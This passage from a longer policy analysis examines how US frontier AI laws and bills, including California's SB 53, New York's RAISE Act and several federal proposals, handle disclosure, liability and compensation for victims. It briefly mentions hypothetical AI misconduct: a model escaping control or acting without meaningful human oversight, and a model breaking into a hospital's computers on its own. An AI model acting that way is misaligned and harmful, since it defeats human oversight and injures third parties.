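A legislature can require a company to disclose risks, reduce them or compensate the people it harms. Most laws on frontier AI focus on disclosure. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which included liability for developers. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), later bills in California and New York moved away from SB 1047's liability provisions and toward transparency.

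California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must also involve a model that provides expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, engages in certain harmful conduct without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Helping someone plan a shooting would not meet this definition on its own, even if more than 50 people died.

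Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A company that skipped a $2 million safeguard promised in its framework could therefore still save money after paying the penalty for one violation.

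SB 53 gives victims of an attack no right to compensation, but it does not limit remedies under existing law, so they could still sue for negligence. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form, unless the other source is also a foundation model. A company therefore cannot avoid the definition by showing that a rival's chatbot provides similar information, although the same argument might defeat causation in a victim's lawsuit.

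New York's RAISE Act also leaves compensation largely to other law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with California's and Illinois's laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. An earlier version of the RAISE Act addressed causation more directly by covering a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

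Three major frontier AI proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release, while the revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. None would override stronger state laws. These powers might prevent an attack, but they would not compensate anyone injured in one.

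*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) names the sponsors of a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that goes further. Hashim and colleagues say it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as breaking into a hospital's computers on their own. The bill is much less likely to cover the invented case, in which the model answered questions and the man did the killing.

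Some proposals use the language of tort law for government oversight. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes senators debating a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Developers would owe that proof to the government, not to the people who might be hurt.

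Two other proposals deal directly with lawsuits. In October 2026 a House Democrat released a draft meant to help people harmed by AI sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin proposed in 2025, would classify AI systems as products, as Sharkey recommends. But Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which criticizes the bill, quotes a provision that would make developers liable when a failure to take reasonable care is a proximate cause of the harm. A provider sued under it could still argue, as ICI did, that the killer's crime was the only proximate cause.
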